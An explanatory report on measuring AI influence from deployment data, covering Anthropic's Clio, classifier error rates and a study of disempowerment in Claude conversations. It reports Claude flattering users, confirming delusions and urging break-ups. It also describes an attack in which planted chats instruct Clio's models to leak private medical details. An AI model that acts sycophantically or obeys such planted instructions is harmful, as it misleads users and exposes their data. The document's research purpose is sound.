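# Measuring AI influence on users from real-world deployment data

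## What is deployment data, and what would it mean to measure influence with it?

Deployment data consists of the records created when people use a released AI system for their own purposes. For an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, it includes conversations, user ratings, counts of how often people come back, results of live product tests, and surveys that the company can link to an account. Researchers have begun to use these records to study influence, meaning a difference in a person's beliefs, values or behaviour that the AI system caused, whether good or bad for that person. Causation is hard to establish from a stored conversation because it contains only what the person and the assistant wrote to each other, and most of the evidence about cause lies outside it.

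In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an AI assistant about her boyfriend. Over several evenings she describes his silences and his temper, pastes in some of his messages and asks whether she is overreacting. The assistant answers that he is manipulative, that her feelings are valid and that she must leave. She replies "you're right", and the next day she writes that she has ended it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one group of those conversations, Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, and users decided to end relationships based on these judgments. AI companies consider such answers a fault. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" as an example of a question that ChatGPT should help a person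 think through without answering it.

The usage log, which is the stored conversations together with metadata such as the time and the model version, would contain every word of this exchange. It would not show whether she had already decided to leave before she typed the first message, or whether her sister had been urging her to go for a year. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned some other source of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but the rest may have had support they didn't mention. The log would also miss later events. If she regrets the break-up in March, she has no particular reason to return to the conversation and say so. Nor would the log show what she would have done had she never asked. Anthropic concedes that its own transcripts leave such questions unanswered: "did Claude change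 anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?"

These gaps shaped what Sharma and colleagues measured. Privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, which usually don't show a user's values, so they mainly rated disempowerment potential, their term for a conversation's risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They used a separate category, actualised disempowerment, for conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The fictional break-up would not qualify by itself, since leaving may have been the right choice by the woman's own values. They detected no actualised cases of distorted value judgments, but they warn against reading this as good news, because their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation.

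### The kinds of deployment data

Conversations are the best-known kind of deployment data, but the other kinds answer different questions.

| Kind | What it contains | What it can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Conversations and their metadata | What people ask, how the assistant answers, how common a pattern is | Earlier beliefs and life outside the chat |
| Feedback data | Conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | What those users liked or disliked at the time | Unrated conversations, and ratings of the answer the user did not get |
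| Usage counts | Number, length and timing of visits | Who uses the product most, and whether use is growing | The reason for a visit |
| A/B test | Outcomes for users whom the company assigns at random to different versions of the product | Whether one version changes a measured outcome relative to another | Outcomes that the company does not measure |
| Linked survey | Questionnaire answers joined to the respondent's usage records | Feelings, beliefs and reported behaviour alongside actual use | People who did not answer, and events that respondents misremember |

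A log of a million conversations is too long to read, so researchers usually sort it with a classifier, a program (here usually a prompted language model) that assigns each conversation to a category. They sort feedback data, the conversations that users chose to rate, in the same way. Feedback data is useful partly because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look back over a year. However, these conversations come only from people who felt strongly enough to click a button, so problematic conversations may be overrepresented.

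Usage counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but says in the same post that less time in the product often means it worked. A daily user might be getting good help with her job, or might have become unable to make a decision alone. Studies of dependence often focus on heavy users, whose use is far above the typical level, but there is no standard cut-off, so each study has to state its own.

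*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data on human-AI interaction. Outside researchers work mostly with transcripts that users have published or chats that volunteers have donated, and people who are willing to share their conversations may differ from those who aren't.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

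Influence is a broader term than persuasion or manipulation, and it need not be intentional. Persuasion is the use of influence to shape what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead relies on evidence and argument that the person can examine.

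These definitions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which uses "persuasion" to cover rational acts, manipulative acts and acts that mix the two. Some philosophers reserve the word for the rational kind. There is less dispute about how common influence is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many are useful because they do. A man who calls an ambulance because an assistant recognised his symptoms has been influenced, so a finding of influence does not by itself show harm.

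A careful reader of the log can sometimes tell manipulation from honest advice, as when the assistant invents a fact or applies crude pressure. More often the answer depends on things outside the text. "He is manipulating you" is a reasonable inference if the boyfriend behaved as described but a reckless one if the user left out important facts, and the transcript has only her account. Researchers can still judge the assistant's conduct. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, shows in the wording. Anthropic looked for it by having a classifier check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. These checks assess what the assistant wrote and don't measure any change in the user.

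*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes process harm, which a manipulative attempt does by disrespecting a person's judgment, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for that person. In the paper's experiments at Google DeepMind, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, which suggests that process harm is not a reliable guide to outcome harm. Counting suspicious phrases in a log is therefore a poor way to measure how many people the assistant influenced.

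The user's messages aren't much better evidence of influence than the assistant's. A user who writes "You're right" may be newly convinced, may have already agreed, or may just be polite. Many users write nothing further. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) sensibly separates the assistant's advice from the buyer's reaction, and counts a missing reaction as unobserved rather than as successful or failed persuasion.

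### Three levels of claim

A researcher may use deployment data to claim that a pattern is common, that it correlates with something else, or that the assistant caused something. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

The first level is prevalence, the share of conversations or users that show a given pattern. For example, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance. Such a figure needs a reasonably accurate classifier, a representative sample of the conversations in question, and a clear unit. *Purchase Advice* starts from a July 2026 commercial survey in which 57.51% of people who use AI at least occasionally recalled buying something on a chatbot's recommendation, and 57.5% recalled deciding against a purchase because of one. The two figures add up to more than 100% because one person can report both experiences,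 and both are shares of users rather than conversations. If 100 people each discuss ten purchases with an assistant, in separate conversations, and each follows its recommendation once, the rate is 100% of people but 10% of conversations.

The second level is association, where two things occur together more often than they would by chance. In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic's explanation is that pressure from the user, combined with a one-sided story, makes it hard for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral. That may well be right, but relationship conversations had both more pushback than other topics and more sycophancy than most, so part of the gap could come from the topic.

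A causal claim, the third level, involves a counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have believed or done without the system, or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment under both conditions. The break-up case has at least two counterfactuals, which may give different answers. Without any assistant, the woman might have asked her sister, heard the same verdict and left on the same day. With an assistant that asked her what she wanted from the relationship, she might have stayed. The first comparison concerns the effect of having an assistant at all, and the second concerns the effect of how it behaves. Researchers have to specify which effect they want to measure.

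Confounding is one of two errors that can make an association look like a causal effect. It occurs when a third factor affects both the use of the assistant and the outcome. For example, people who carry umbrellas have wetter shoes than people who don't, because rain causes both. Similarly, a failing relationship can lead people both to ask an assistant for advice and to separate, so users who ask about their partners would break up more often than other users even if the assistant had no effect. Loneliness can also confound comparisons of heavy users with everyone else.

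Selection bias arises when the people or conversations observed differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. A restaurant owner who relies on online reviews, for example, hears mainly from customers who loved or hated their meal. A similar problem complicates a trend that Sharma and colleagues found in their feedback data, where the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over time, particularly after May 2025. The timing fits Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it also fits a change in who was giving feedback. As models fail less often at ordinary tasks, fewer people have cause to complain about bad code, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Users may also have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

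Such questions are easier to answer when users' exposure differs for reasons unrelated to their own characteristics. A company can create such a difference with an A/B test. Researchers can occasionally find one in a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as an outage changes people's exposure. Collecting more conversations of the same kind would not settle these questions, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias in place.

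### What laboratory studies leave open

Laboratory studies of persuasion use a control group to estimate what participants would have believed or done without the AI conversation, a comparison that logs lack. The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, are typical. Participants from crowd-work platforms rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read static information cards. Everyone rated the belief again and then chose whether to commit to the position in several ways, including with money.

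Unlike these participants, the woman with the boyfriend chose the subject, and it matters to her more than a question assigned by a researcher. Nobody pays her to keep reading, so she can close the app whenever she likes, but she can also return every evening for months and grow to trust it. The experiment measures belief minutes after the chat, when a shift may be at its largest or may not have begun to build up. In the experimental conditions, Gemini also had a covert goal and argued for one side, while an ordinary assistant mostly responds to what its user wants to know. The laboratory result could therefore overestimate or underestimate influence in daily life.

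Even in the laboratory, people's impressions don't reliably predict their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ. Longer trials help only partly. Mitchell and colleagues note that these trials typically last weeks, that participants drop out, and that people who know a researcher is logging their chats may use the assistant differently.

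The most authoritative survey of the evidence from outside the laboratory is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts produced with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI systems change beliefs in experiments, in one case with an effect that lasted two months (Costello and colleagues, 2024), but finds only "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or effective compared with content that people write. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their products, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only around 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is categorised as AI-generated.

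Bengio and colleagues offer three reasons why effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong and changing one's mind both have greater consequences when something real is at stake, and people who meet competing viewpoints are less influenced by any one source. These reasons apply best to a propagandist who has to find an audience, and unevenly to an AI assistant. An assistant doesn't have to find an audience, because users open the app themselves, and according to the Report, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. High stakes should make users more careful, but they are also why users ask the assistant, and competing viewpoints protect users only if they hear some.

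The finding also partly reflects how little anyone has measured. Bengio and colleagues call for more research under realistic conditions but acknowledge that ethical concerns make it difficult. They covered work published before December 2025, so they missed Sharma and colleagues' analysis of ordinary Claude conversations by a month.

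## How can millions of private conversations be analysed, and how accurate are the counts?

Sharma and colleagues analysed the 1.5 million conversations in their study using Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Because users confide personal and business secrets to an assistant, Clio has language models read the conversations instead of staff (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). This is also cheap, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

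### How Clio works

An analysis begins with a sample of conversations. The published research covers the free and Pro versions of Claude and leaves out business customers. Anthropic has drawn its samples in two ways, which can give different counts. One is to pick conversations at random, so that each has the same chance of being included. The other is to pick Claude's answers at random and keep the conversations they belong to, which makes a conversation with fifty answers far more likely to be included than one with a single answer. A pattern that appears mostly in long conversations will therefore look more common in the second kind of sample.

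Clio then extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. A simple program can count the turns, but a model has to work out what the user wanted. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, which was prompted to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. An evening of messages from the hypothetical woman with the boyfriend might become "The user asked whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative."

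An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place summaries with similar meanings near each other. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic doesn't publish k, because knowing it would help people who coordinate abuse across many accounts keep their activity too small for Clio to pick out as a cluster.

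A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. Clio then groups the clusters into broader ones. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. A user asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio filed the question under "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation", and under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" at the top level. The top-level label is accurate, but so broad that a reader would learn almost nothing about the question from it.

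Two further filters protect privacy. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model audits the remaining descriptions on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries contained private information, while no cluster description scored 3 or lower. The auditing model produced these scores, and it had judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly.

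These protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

### What the 94% accuracy figure covers

Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations, which Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the topics, then matched each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably affected both the sorting and the quality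 of the test conversations.

The test used conversations that a model had written to fit a topic, whereas real users change the subject, use slang and leave things unsaid. It also included no rare topics, since each topic had nearly a thousand conversations on average. More importantly for the study of influence, it measured only whether Clio correctly identified a conversation's topic. Clio could correctly file the woman's messages under relationship advice without detecting whether Claude had flattered her, let alone whether it had changed her mind.

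Tamkin and colleagues also had reviewers compare 200 real conversations with their summaries by hand. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This weakness matters for research on influence because many of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe build up over dozens of exchanges.

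Clio's clusters are a poor tool for counting rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds patterns that many conversations share, so it can miss a single extreme case. Sharma and colleagues therefore first used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on seven scales from "none" to "severe", and they used clustering to describe what the rated conversations had in common. Their headline rates depend on the accuracy of the screening and the ratings, which the 94% figure doesn't measure.

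### What each privacy choice hides

For its 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab of emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI used classifiers that processed conversations and passed on only category labels, such as whether a conversation showed signs of loneliness. The company tied these labels to internal user identifiers. The researchers received no summaries of what users had written, but they could add up one person's labels over time and compare them with that person's usage or survey answers.

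The labels cover only what someone thought to ask about in advance. One of Sharma and colleagues' clusters contains users who let Claude's tarot readings guide major decisions, a category few researchers would have listed. Labels are also hard to check, because a researcher who has only the label can't find out why it was wrong. The method keeps the text private, but a table of which accounts seem lonely is itself sensitive.

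Sharma and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they analysed each conversation in isolation. If the woman opened a new chat every evening for a week, the researchers would see seven unconnected conversations, perhaps all rated mild, and couldn't tell that one person was becoming steadily more certain. Without links between conversations, researchers also can't tell whether a hundred worrying conversations came from a hundred people or from one.

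Deleting conversations quickly protects users but leaves less history to study. Sharma and colleagues' main sample covers a single week in December 2025, which is why their longer trend uses rated conversations. A company could keep the labels after deleting the text, which would preserve a record of whatever it was already measuring. But if a new concern came up later, nobody could apply a new classifier to the deleted conversations.

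Some losses affect particular study designs. For example, the 2024 version of Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, so researchers couldn't use it to compare a region that had an outage with one that didn't.

### An attack on Clio, and a mathematical alternative

Clio's privacy tests measure how its filters perform on ordinary conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an attacker can defeat them. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which illness that person discussed with Claude. The attacker writes chats that mention the known details, so that Clio will place them in the same cluster as the target's chat. The chats also tell Clio's summarising model not to reword the planted text, and ask the model that describes the cluster to include the private information. The attacker sends one chat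 fewer than the minimum cluster size, so if the target's chat joins them, the cluster is just large enough for Clio to describe. The attacker can then look for the illness in the published description.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations from WildChat. It recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the histories it reported were almost always correct. Fewer chats were vulnerable in larger datasets, but the privacy audit failed to detect major leaks. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that the system omits private or sensitive details, but the attack suggests that this describes how Clio normally works and is not a guarantee. The attack may matter for accuracy too, since text that can steer a summarising model could presumably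 steer a classifier.

Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It also reported that a third-party audit had failed to reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who knows a study's design and plants chats to exploit it. However, they accept that an attack on the live service might require millions of planted conversations. They have found a real weakness in Clio's design but haven't shown that anyone's data leaked.

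Their preferred remedy is differential privacy, which limits by mathematical proof how much a result can reveal about anyone. The method adds random noise to an analysis, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. Formally, an analysis M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

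Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google Research describe a system that avoids this difficulty. It clusters conversations with a differentially private algorithm and uses noisy counts to select keywords common in each cluster. A model then writes the cluster's description from these keywords, so the description is very unlikely to include a detail from a single conversation. Google has since used the system on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests for Nano Banana, Google's image generator, and reports that evaluators in the original tests preferred Urania's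 summaries to those of a non-private pipeline. Both assessments come from Google, and Peter Kairouz is an author of both *Urania* and the attack on Clio.

Differential privacy has its own drawbacks. A pattern that occurs in only five conversations must be left out of the results, because otherwise they would depend too heavily on those five. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. Researchers could then learn how many conversations concern relationships and how many contain sycophancy, but not how often the two occur together. If each person contributes one conversation and ε is 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a simple count, which hardly matters when the count is several hundred. Classifier errors can distort the same count far more.

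### Why rare patterns are hard to count

The accuracy of a classifier depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged. In a hypothetical example, an assistant seriously distorted the user's beliefs in 500 out of 1,000,000 conversations, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. Most real classifiers would do worse.

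| | True cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | about 500 | about 950 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 999,000 | about 999,050 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flags are false, and the observed rate of 0.095% is nearly twice the true rate of 0.05%. The classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary conversation in 2,000, but there are almost 2,000 ordinary conversations for every true case.

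If researchers know both rates, they can correct the count. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier caught and other conversations that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00095 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), or about 0.0005, the correct 0.05%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when they survey a population for a disease with an imperfect test.

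The estimated prevalence depends on very small differences in specificity. If specificity were 99.99%, the same 950 flags would imply a prevalence of about 0.094%. If it were 99.90%, the formula would give a negative number, because more than 950 false flags would be expected. Measuring specificity this precisely requires people to read a great many conversations. Even if they checked 6,000 ordinary conversations and found no false flags, they could be 95% confident only that specificity was at least about 99.95%.

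A narrow confidence interval doesn't correct for the classifier's errors. Sharma and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty from studying a sample instead of every conversation. In the example, the interval would run from about 0.089% to 0.101% and would exclude the true rate. Analysing ten times as many conversations would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, because the classifier would keep making the same kinds of error.

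Another approach is to check samples of both flagged and unflagged items. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) does this for a classifier that looks for posts in which AI agents reveal information about their owners. Human annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts, or 77.2%, and found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, or 1.7%. This second figure is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures, although the paper calls it a false negative rate, which means the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. The two can differ greatly. If the classifier flagged 1,000 posts and left 100,000 unflagged, for example, these error rates would mean that it found 772 disclosures and missed about 1,660, or about two-thirds of the total. Checking samples in this way is impractical for very rare events. In the example with a million conversations, only about one unflagged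 conversation in 20,000 is a missed case, so a sample of 361 would almost certainly contain none.

Errors also accumulate when a company combines labels by user. Suppose someone has 200 conversations, none of them a true case, and the classifier's errors are independent. With a specificity of 99.95%, the chance of at least one false flag is about 9.5%. A study that counts every user with a flagged conversation would wrongly count almost one in ten such people, and it would wrongly count heavy users more often than light users simply because they have more conversations. Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring several flags or by using the share of each user's conversations that are flagged.

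### How Sharma and colleagues checked their ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with a human labeller on 50 English-language conversations from the feedback data. The labeller rated each conversation on all seven scales, which produced 350 ratings. Claude gave exactly the same rating in 74.29% of cases and came within one severity level in 96.29%. The remaining 13 ratings differed by more than one level.

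The 96.29% measures agreement within one level on a scale that has only four: none, mild, moderate and severe. If the human ratings were spread evenly across these levels, random guesses would fall within one level 62.5% of the time. A program that answered "mild" to everything would score 75%, although it would never find a severe case. Errors of one level can also affect the results, because many of the study's figures count conversations rated moderate or severe, and a mistake between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation is counted.

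The choice of conversations also limits the test. Sharma and colleagues included extra conversations that an initial classifier had rated as severe. This was sensible, because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained no severe cases, but it means that the test can't measure how often Claude wrongly flags ordinary conversations. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged none of 50 ordinary conversations, its false positive rate could still be almost 6%, far above the rates that the study reports. With one labeller, the test also can't measure how often two careful people would disagree about the same conversation.

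The screening step also adds errors. It retained almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or with an "amplifying factor", a circumstance, such as the user's vulnerability, that may increase the risk. If the main classifier then caught 90% of the relevant conversations it received, the two steps together would catch about 81%. But screening should also reduce false positives, because an ordinary conversation has to pass both steps to be counted.

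Validation was most limited for actualised disempowerment, the category for conversations with signs that harm had occurred. Sharma and colleagues found a handful of positive examples in the feedback data and adjusted the prompts until Claude's output matched their own judgment. They argue that for such a rare event even a few confirmed examples suggest a low false positive rate. Claude reported actualised reality distortion in only 0.048% of conversations, so the false positive rate must be low, but a rate of about that size would still produce nearly all of those flags. The examples are also a weak test of the prompts, because the prompts were adjusted to fit them. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise estimates, and the rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

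### Claude as the judge of Claude

In these studies, Claude models both took part in the conversations and rated them. About 60% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rater was Opus 4.5, a model from the same company and generation. The two may share blind spots. If training has taught both to treat warm agreement as good service, Opus 4.5 could give a "mild" rating to an answer that most people would find alarming.

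A model judge can also be too severe. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether models help users get around unjust rules, compared a model's judgments with those of two human reviewers on 200 cases. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge's kappa with the two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the tested model had helped, deflected or refused. It fell to 0.56 and 0.50 on harm, because the judge reported harm more often than the reviewers did. Whenever the judge found no harm, the reviewers' consensus agreed. A model may therefore judge quite reliably whether Claude told someone to leave her partner, but much less reliably whether this advice distorted her judgment.

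Agreement between two models from the same developer is weak evidence that either is right. Tamkin and colleagues looked for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers by comparing them with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, and treated Claude's ratings as correct. They had some basis for this, since Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. But the comparison can only reveal mistakes in conversations where Claude and the classifiers disagree.

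Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so outside researchers can test for shared blind spots. The researchers could have models from several companies rate the same WildChat conversations and compare the results with ratings from several people. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so to test whether Claude is lenient towards its own answers, the researchers would first have to collect conversations with Claude from volunteers. If Claude rated its own answers consistently more leniently than the other raters did, that would suggest that Anthropic's rates are too low.

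## How often do assistants risk distorting users' beliefs, values and actions?

Sharma and colleagues estimate that about one Claude conversation in 1,300 has a severe potential to distort what the user believes. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and describe it as the first large-scale study of its kind. What the estimate means depends heavily on how they define distortion.

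### What Sharma and colleagues counted

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort the person's view of reality by wrongly convincing them that the land is degraded scrub. It might distort their value judgment by pressing them to rank economic needs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might distort their action by writing a public comment for them that misstates a view they still hold.

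The ratings cover only the potential for these distortions. The researchers compare the assistant's position to that of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. This gives the doctor an opportunity to do harm, even if the doctor never abuses it.

For reality distortion, a "mild" rating means that Claude let a minor error pass or flattered the user, "moderate" means that it validated a questionable belief, and "severe" means that it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The other two scales depend more on the user's behaviour. A severe rating for value judgments means that the user systematically hands moral questions to Claude, and a severe rating for actions means that the user hands over many decisions in several parts of life.

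The remaining four scales cover the amplifying factors: vulnerability (such as a crisis or isolation), emotional attachment to Claude, reliance on it for daily functioning, and authority projection, which means treating Claude as a superior whose judgment outranks one's own.

### How common the ratings were

The screening step kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. Anthropic has published approximate rates for each level, as shares of the whole sample:

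| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
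| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appears in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. It is the most common of the three distortions at the severe level, but action distortion is the most common at the mild and moderate levels. The rating scales probably explain part of this difference, since a single conversation seldom covers enough of someone's life to be rated severe for action distortion.

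Severe cases of authority projection oddly outnumber moderate ones by more than two to one. A user who calls Claude "Master" may be rated severe straight away. Some of the flagged users had made Claude call *them* "Master", which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge as a classifier error. Other flagged conversations contained code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of all conversations but in about 1 in 100 of those that passed the screening. Around 40% of the sample involved software development, where such problems hardly ever arise. If programmers moved to a separate coding product, the overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

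Rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three distortions, compared with roughly 5% for society and culture, 5% for health and wellness, and under 1% for software. The 8% is approximate, as Anthropic's summary of the study gives a figure nearer 9.5%. Across all subjects, between 0.9% and 1.9% of conversations reached this threshold, depending on how often the three ratings overlapped, so the rate for relationship conversations was roughly four to nine times the average.

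The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor. The researchers expected this pattern, but it is partly a result of overlap between the scales. A user who trusts Claude's judgment over her own meets criteria for both severe value judgment distortion and authority projection. The same model also made all the ratings from the same transcript, so a long, emotional conversation could raise several ratings at once.

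### What happened in the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues sorted the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters of about 55 each. Opus 4.5 then coded each cluster's description, for example by the method of distortion. Calculating the share of conversations in each category this way assumes that a description fits every conversation in its cluster, but the researchers noticed during development that some descriptions weren't entirely faithful to the transcripts.

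Claude seldom invented facts. It more often agreed with what the user already suspected, or claimed certainty about a question nobody could settle from the evidence, such as whether an ambiguous glance meant love. The most common subject was other people's thoughts and feelings. In most clusters, the distortion grew as the conversation continued. Some users moved from a vague suspicion to an elaborate theory in which relatives, colleagues and intelligence services were persecuting them, and took each confirmation from Claude as proof. Others came to believe they were prophets or had solved a famous math problem.

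Claude's value judgments were mostly about people in the user's life, including spouses, parents and managers. These conversations usually stayed at the same level, with users repeatedly returning to the same conflict to ask new questions about who was right.

Action distortion mostly consisted of complete scripts. In one cluster, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to a romantic interest. Claude wrote the text, chose the emojis and advised users to wait three or four hours before sending it. Users often sent such messages unchanged and came straight back for the next one.

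Users in all three groups commonly asked for the kind of response they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" They usually accepted the answer and rarely pushed back. Anthropic concludes that users are "not being passively manipulated" and that they voluntarily hand over their judgment while Claude obliges. The transcripts support the claim that users started these exchanges. However, the definitions for value judgments and actions select for users who delegate, so it is unsurprising that most of these users sought direction. The result is more informative for reality distortion, which is defined mainly by what Claude wrote.

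Claude can also influence users even when they ask for validation. The hypothetical woman who asks whether she is overreacting may want permission to leave or a reason to stay, and Claude's answer could matter a great deal in either case.

### Objections to the framework

Confident advice is rated as riskier than hedged advice, but it can be right. In one cluster of conversations, Claude told users with near certainty that their spouses were abusive, based only on the users' accounts. Some of those spouses presumably were abusive, and answering every account of violence with a question about the user's values would serve users poorly. The rating model could not tell which accounts were accurate any better than Claude could. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should take precedence over empowerment in an acute crisis, and they stress that potential for harm is not actual harm. Even so,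 a conversation in which Claude correctly and firmly identified abuse could add to the reported rate.

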